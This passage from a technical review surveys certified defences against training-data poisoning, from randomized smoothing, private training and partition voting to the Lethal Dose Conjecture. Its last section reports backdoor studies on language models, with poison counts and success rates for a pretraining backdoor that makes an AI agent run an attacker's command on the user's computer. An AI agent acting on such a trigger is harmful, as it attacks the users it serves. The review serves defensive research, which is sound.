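They compared their method with RAB on handwritten 1s and 7s, allowing changes of size 1 to each poisoned image and to the test image. Their certified accuracy was still over 45% when the attacker could poison 2% of the training set, or about 260 images. RAB's fell to a trivial level once the share passed 0.5%, or about 65 images. RAB trains every model on all the poison, and altering 65 images by 1 each moves the training set by about 8, far beyond any radius RAB could certify with usable noise. However, a classifier that always answers "1"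 would keep about 50% accuracy against any amount of poison, which is more than their method certifies at 2%.

The noise helps only against small changes. On ten-digit MNIST, Rose and Oprea certified robustness to substantially more poison than plain bagging did when the attacker could move each image by a distance of 1. At a distance of 2, the advantage almost disappeared. Noise strong enough to cover larger changes makes the images too hard to classify, so the defender does better with bagging alone. Without poison, plain bagging always had the higher certified accuracy.

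Random label flips are even more destructive, because the label is the model's only signal of what to learn. They improved on plain bagging only in two-class tasks. In the task of telling 1s from 7s, heavy noise on images and labels gave some certificates against poisoning of up to 3.5% of the training set.

These experiments used 10,000 models for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task. Rose and Oprea also say they do not understand the trade-off between smaller bags and more noise very well, so a defender has to find a good combination by trial and error.

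### Differentially private training

The randomness can also be inside the training algorithm. Differential privacy is a property of randomized training that limits how much one example can affect the outcome. It was designed to keep models from revealing personal data. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set B of possible outcomes,

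P(outcome in B | D) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome in B | D′) + δ.

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example, which also limits how much one poisoned example can change the model's predictions. Suppose there are two classes, δ is negligible, ε is 0.3, and 90% of training runs label a photograph "stop sign". Each malicious change can multiply the probability of the wrong label by at most e^0.3. After five changes, that probability is at most 45%, so "stop sign" is still the more likely label. After six, the upper bound is about 60%, so "stop sign" is no longer guaranteed to win.

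The usual way to train a neural network like this is DP-SGD. At each step, the algorithm picks a random batch of examples and calculates how each one would change the model. It shortens any change that exceeds a fixed length, adds Gaussian noise to the total and uses the result to update the model. A poisoned example can influence the model again on every pass through the data, so longer training weakens the certificate.

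Early certificates based on private training were weak. Ma, Zhu and Hsu derived one in 2019 that bounds average accuracy. When Jia and colleagues applied it to handwritten 1s and 7s, it gave no guarantee against 50 poisoned examples, while bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95%. Weber and colleagues also tried private training for RAB's base models and saw no significant improvement.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, a 2026 paper by Saxena and colleagues, gets more out of the same training. Earlier work summarised the privacy of an algorithm in one or two numbers. Saxena and colleagues use its whole privacy profile δ(ε), the smallest δ that works for each ε. If p₁ is a lower bound on the winner's probability and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the prediction is safe when

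max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the lowest probability the winner can have after the attack. The second is the lowest probability, also after the attack, that the answer is something other than the runner-up. If they add up to more than one, the winner must still be more probable than the runner-up.

The paper also reports a mistake in an earlier published certificate for DP-SGD, by Liu and colleagues (2023). Their analysis leaves out part of how influence grows as the attacker changes more examples.

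### Combining private training with test-time noise

Privacy researchers have good methods for calculating the combined profile of several randomized steps. Saxena and colleagues use these methods to combine private training with Gaussian noise on the test image. This gives the joint guarantee against an attacker who inserts or removes up to R training examples and adds a trigger of limited size.

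They do the same for DPA by reading its vote as a random choice of one part and the model trained on it. If there are N parts, the attacker changes R examples, and the noise on the test image has the profile δ_b(ε), the combined profile is

δ_c(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε).

The chosen part contains poison with probability R/N, and the proof then assumes the attacker has full control. Otherwise only the trigger matters, and the noise limits its effect. With 100 parts, ten changes and no trigger (ε = 0), the condition requires a lead of 20 votes in 100, as in ordinary DPA. A trigger half as large as the standard deviation of the noise raises the required lead to about 56.

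Saxena and colleagues count a substituted example as one change. That is correct if the defender assigns examples to parts by their position in a list, but not if the defender uses DPA's usual hash. Rose and Oprea therefore double the count for parts assigned by hash when they derive the same formula.

The DPA version takes little compute by the standards of this field. The defender trains the 100 or so models once and then only classifies noisy copies of each test image. For DP-SGD, the defender must train many models to estimate the class probabilities, and must check R + 1 cases, one for each split of the R changes into insertions and removals. Saxena and colleagues list both requirements as limitations, along with the accuracy lost to the noise. Their experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, so the certificates do not cover poison in the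 pre-training data.

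## How much poison can any defence tolerate, and do the guarantees reach large models?

On CIFAR-10, DPA's median certificate covers only nine insertions and removals among 50,000 images. A better defence might tolerate many more, or nine might already be close to the limit for any defence. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi propose a general limit that depends on how much clean data is needed to learn a task.

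### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The conjecture concerns one test input at a time. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner can reliably classify that input. According to the conjecture, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than N/n insertions and removals, up to a constant factor. If a photograph takes 1,000 examples to classify, a training set of 50,000 can withstand at most on the order of 50 changes. With more changes than that, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can reduce any learner to guessing. A handwritten 1 is easier to learn than an 8, so its classification should tolerate more poison.

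The conjecture leaves out learners that ignore their training data, such as a classifier that always answers "stop sign".

Intuitively, if N/n of the examples are poisoned, a random sample of n examples includes one of them on average, so the learner can no longer rely on getting n clean ones. Wang and colleagues also give a more careful argument. Suppose the data could come from either of two distributions that differ in 1% of examples, and the right label for the input depends on which one it is. A learner needs at least about 100 clean examples to tell them apart, because a smaller sample will probably contain nothing that distinguishes them. But an attacker who changes 1% of the training set can make data from one distribution look just like data from the other.

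They prove matching bounds for three simplified tasks:

- **Naming clusters.** The learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match k clusters to k labels. This takes on the order of k examples, and poisoning a share of about 1/k defeats any defence.
- **Memorising.** Each of m unrelated inputs has its own label. This takes about m examples, and the fatal share is about 1/m.
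- **Separating Gaussian clouds.** The inputs in each of k classes scatter around a centre. If Δ measures how much closer the test input is to its own centre than to the next one, learning takes at least about k/Δ examples, and the fatal share is at most about Δ/k.

In the Gaussian case, k/Δ is only a lower bound on n. If learning takes more examples than that, the proof does not rule out a defence that tolerates more than N/n changes.

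Nobody seems to have published a general proof or refutation of the conjecture since 2022. Taken literally, it gives a limit that looks too low when labels are noisy. Suppose a task has a single input, labelled "yes" in 51% of examples and "no" in the rest. Identifying the more common label with 90% confidence takes about 4,100 clean examples, so for a training set of one million the conjectured limit is around 240 changes. But a learner that picks the more common label would count 510,000 "yes" and 490,000 "no", and an attacker would have to insert or remove about 20,000 examples to change its answer. If the split is 50.1% to 49.9%, the conjectured limit, N/n, falls to about two, while the attacker still needs about 2,000 changes. No single constant factor can account for the gap in both cases. The conjecture is probably a better guide to tasks like CIFAR-10, where a photograph of a frog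 is nearly always labelled "frog".

### What the conjecture implies for voting

If the conjecture is right, no defence can improve on DPA by more than a constant factor, except by using base models that learn from fewer examples. With n examples for each base model, DPA divides the training set into N/n parts. If the correct label then leads by 40% of the votes, DPA certifies the prediction against 0.2 × N/n changes. A constant factor can still matter a lot in practice, since a fivefold improvement on CIFAR-10 would raise the median certificate from nine changes to 45.

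Wang and colleagues tested this by training DPA's base models with stronger data augmentation, which shows a model randomly distorted copies of its training images. On CIFAR-10, the new base models matched the accuracy of the old ones with half as much data, so the defender could use twice as many parts. This roughly doubled the number of changes that DPA could certify at a similar accuracy. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the base models needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the number of changes DPA could certify more than tripled. However, the new base models also trained for three to five times as many passes through the data, with a different learning rate and batch size, so augmentation may not account for all of the improvement.

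The conjecture also implies that any defence much stronger than DPA must contain a more data-efficient learner. Certified nearest-neighbour classifiers seemed much stronger on CIFAR-10, where they tolerated far more poison than DPA when the defender could accept low accuracy. They compare images by hand-designed features that describe the direction of edges. When Wang and colleagues used the same features in DPA's base models, DPA's certificates rose to a similar level.

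### Attackers who choose their target

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies how much error an attacker can cause by choosing the poison after seeing the test example. If the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the training set, for example as √N for N training examples, any task that is learnable from clean data remains learnable, with certificates. The proof builds on DPA. If the attacker instead controls a fixed share of the data, they can push the error towards 100% on some linear classification tasks.

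*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) calculates the lowest error that any learner can guarantee when an attacker replaces a share η of the training examples. If some classifier in the family being learned fits the clean data perfectly, this error is proportional to dη. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of the family's flexibility, defined as the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, d is three. With d = 10 and 0.1% poison, the error is about 1%, times a constant.

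This agrees with the Lethal Dose Conjecture. Learning such a family to error ε from clean data takes n examples, where n is on the order of d/ε. By the formula from Hanneke and colleagues, the poisoned share that keeps the error at ε is about ε/d, or 1/n. They therefore proved the N/n limit for average error on the hardest task in a family, but not for every individual input.

Noisy labels make targeted attacks much more damaging. When no classifier fits the data perfectly, the extra error grows as √(dη), according to *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025). With d = 10 and 0.1% poison, that is about 10%, compared with 1% when some classifier does fit perfectly, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The learner also has to randomize its answers to achieve this error. Suppose 51% of labels are "yes" and the attacker can change 2% of the examples.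 If the learner always answers with the majority label, an attacker who knows the test example's label can always make the majority wrong, so the learner errs every time instead of 49% of the time. Changing a few labels has less effect on a learner that answers at random, with odds that shift gradually as the count changes. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the same error is achievable even if the attacker sees the learner's random bits in advance.

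These theorems are of little use for modern neural networks. A network with millions of weights has such a large VC dimension that dη exceeds one for almost any amount of poison, which makes the guarantee meaningless.

### A vote on ImageNet

Wang and Feizi also used their reduced-resolution ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, to measure how much DPA reduces accuracy and adds to computing time on a much larger dataset than earlier work used. To save computation, they made the base models narrower as the number of parts increased. The computation needed to run a network grows roughly with the square of its width, so they divided the width by √k for k parts. In principle, k narrow models then need about as much computation as one wide model.

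| Parts (k) | Accuracy | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Largest possible certificate (insertions and removals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds | 0 |
| 3 | 35.9% | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds | 1 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 3.3 hours | 30 seconds | 2 |
| 7 | 26.0% | 3.0 hours | 45 seconds | 3 |
| 9 | 23.6% | 2.9 hours | 56 seconds | 4 |
| 16 | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds | 8 |

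On a single graphics card, training the 16 models took less time than training the ordinary one. Classification took nearly six times as long, because some parts of a network, such as the final layer that chooses among 1,000 classes, don't shrink with the square of the width.

The more serious drawback is lower accuracy, which fell by 17 percentage points when the data was split into only three parts and by 34 points with 16 parts. In return, 16 votes can certify a prediction against at most eight changes to the data, or one per 160,000 images.

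The loss in accuracy was smaller on easier versions of the task. When Wang and Feizi counted an answer as correct if the right class was among a model's top 100 guesses, splitting the data into 16 parts gave 83% accuracy, compared with 97% for the ordinary model. As a rule of thumb for choosing the number of parts, they suggest dividing the size of the training set by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. This is N/n again, and a defender can estimate it with little compute by training one base model on a small part of the data.

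### Certifying one ordinary model

Certifying a single model would avoid splitting the data, but the proof would then have to account for how poison affects training.

One way to obtain a guarantee is to follow the training run step by step. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, describe an earlier method from their group, Abstract Gradient Training, which tracks the range of values each weight in the network could take under any allowed attack. If every combination of weights within the final ranges gives the same label, no allowed attack can change the prediction. The ranges usually include many combinations that no attack could produce, and this excess grows as training continues. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds can become useless within a few training steps, especially with more than two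 classes, and that Abstract Gradient Training had been tested only on small multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network.

The 2026 paper removes the excess by writing the whole problem as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variables record which examples the attacker changes, the value of every weight after every training step, and the final predictions. A solver searches for the most damaging attack and calculates an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. If the worst attack it finds does as much damage as the limit allows, the answer is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

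This approach is currently practical only for tiny problems. All the models in the experiments had a single linear layer, and the largest training set had 320 examples. On a set of 100 two-dimensional points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attack flipped five labels or fewer. The certificates also assume a fixed random seed and a fixed order of training examples, and they cover attacks that replace training examples but not attacks that insert new ones.

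Kernel-based certificates scale better. As the layers of a neural network become wider, its training behaves more like a kernel method, a simpler model that classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples. With strong enough regularisation, each training label contributes to a total in proportion to that similarity. In a two-class model, the sign of the total gives the prediction, so the defender can find the smallest successful attack by flipping the labels with the largest contributions until the sign changes. Each flip lowers the total by twice the label's contribution. If the total is 10 and the largest contributions are 4 and 3, the first flip lowers it to 2 and the second to −4, so the prediction survives one flip but not two.

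This shortcut let Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify single models on all of CIFAR-10 against label flips, whereas an earlier kernel certificate, LabelCert, could handle only a few hundred training examples. Their CIFAR-10 network was infinitely wide but otherwise very simple, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation. Its inputs were features from a network that had already learned from the unlabelled images. Rose and Oprea's review of earlier work lists other kernel certificates that also cover altered inputs and backdoors, for support vector machines and graph neural networks.

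### Attacks on language models

Successful attacks on language models use far more poison than these certificates cover. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor barely changed across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. As few as 250 documents were enough, according to Davies and Gal's (2025) summary of the work.

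More complicated backdoors seem to need more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens, then trained the models further on clean data. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if it worked at least once in 32 tries. The attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for a model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. A second kind of trigger succeeded on 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. When they cut the poison to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the second trigger still succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run.

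Existing certificates for language models don't cover this kind of attack. Ghitu and Wicker's guarantees apply to fine-tuning data, but these backdoors enter during pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge collection of text. To cover pretraining with DPA, a developer would have to split the collection by document and pretrain a separate model on each part. A certificate against 250 insertions requires a lead of 500 votes, which takes at least 500 models even if they all agree. If the leading answer is ahead by 40% of the votes, it takes 1,250 models.

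The total compute for training might be manageable, because each model would see only a small part of the data. Quality is a bigger problem, since splitting 260 billion tokens into 500 parts leaves about 520 million per model, less than a tenth of what the smallest model in the 2025 study received. Giving each model 6 billion tokens would take 3 trillion in total, and every answer would require running 500 small models instead of one large one.

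Defending against the larger attacks from Hu and colleagues looks far less realistic. Protection against 2,500 poisoned documents would need at least 5,000 models. The 0.1% poisoning rate meant about 500,000 poisoned documents, so protection would need a million models, each trained on about 100,000 tokens.

These attacks show how large a certificate would have to be to rule them out. They do not prove that defence is impossible, because the developers they succeeded against used no certified defence. For the attack on agents, an ordinary poisoning certificate would be enough, because models trained on clean data never ran the command, with or without the trigger. The results from Souly and colleagues are also partly encouraging for defenders. If the number of documents an attacker needs stays near 250 as training sets grow, a developer can keep splitting the data into 500 parts and train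 each model on more data.
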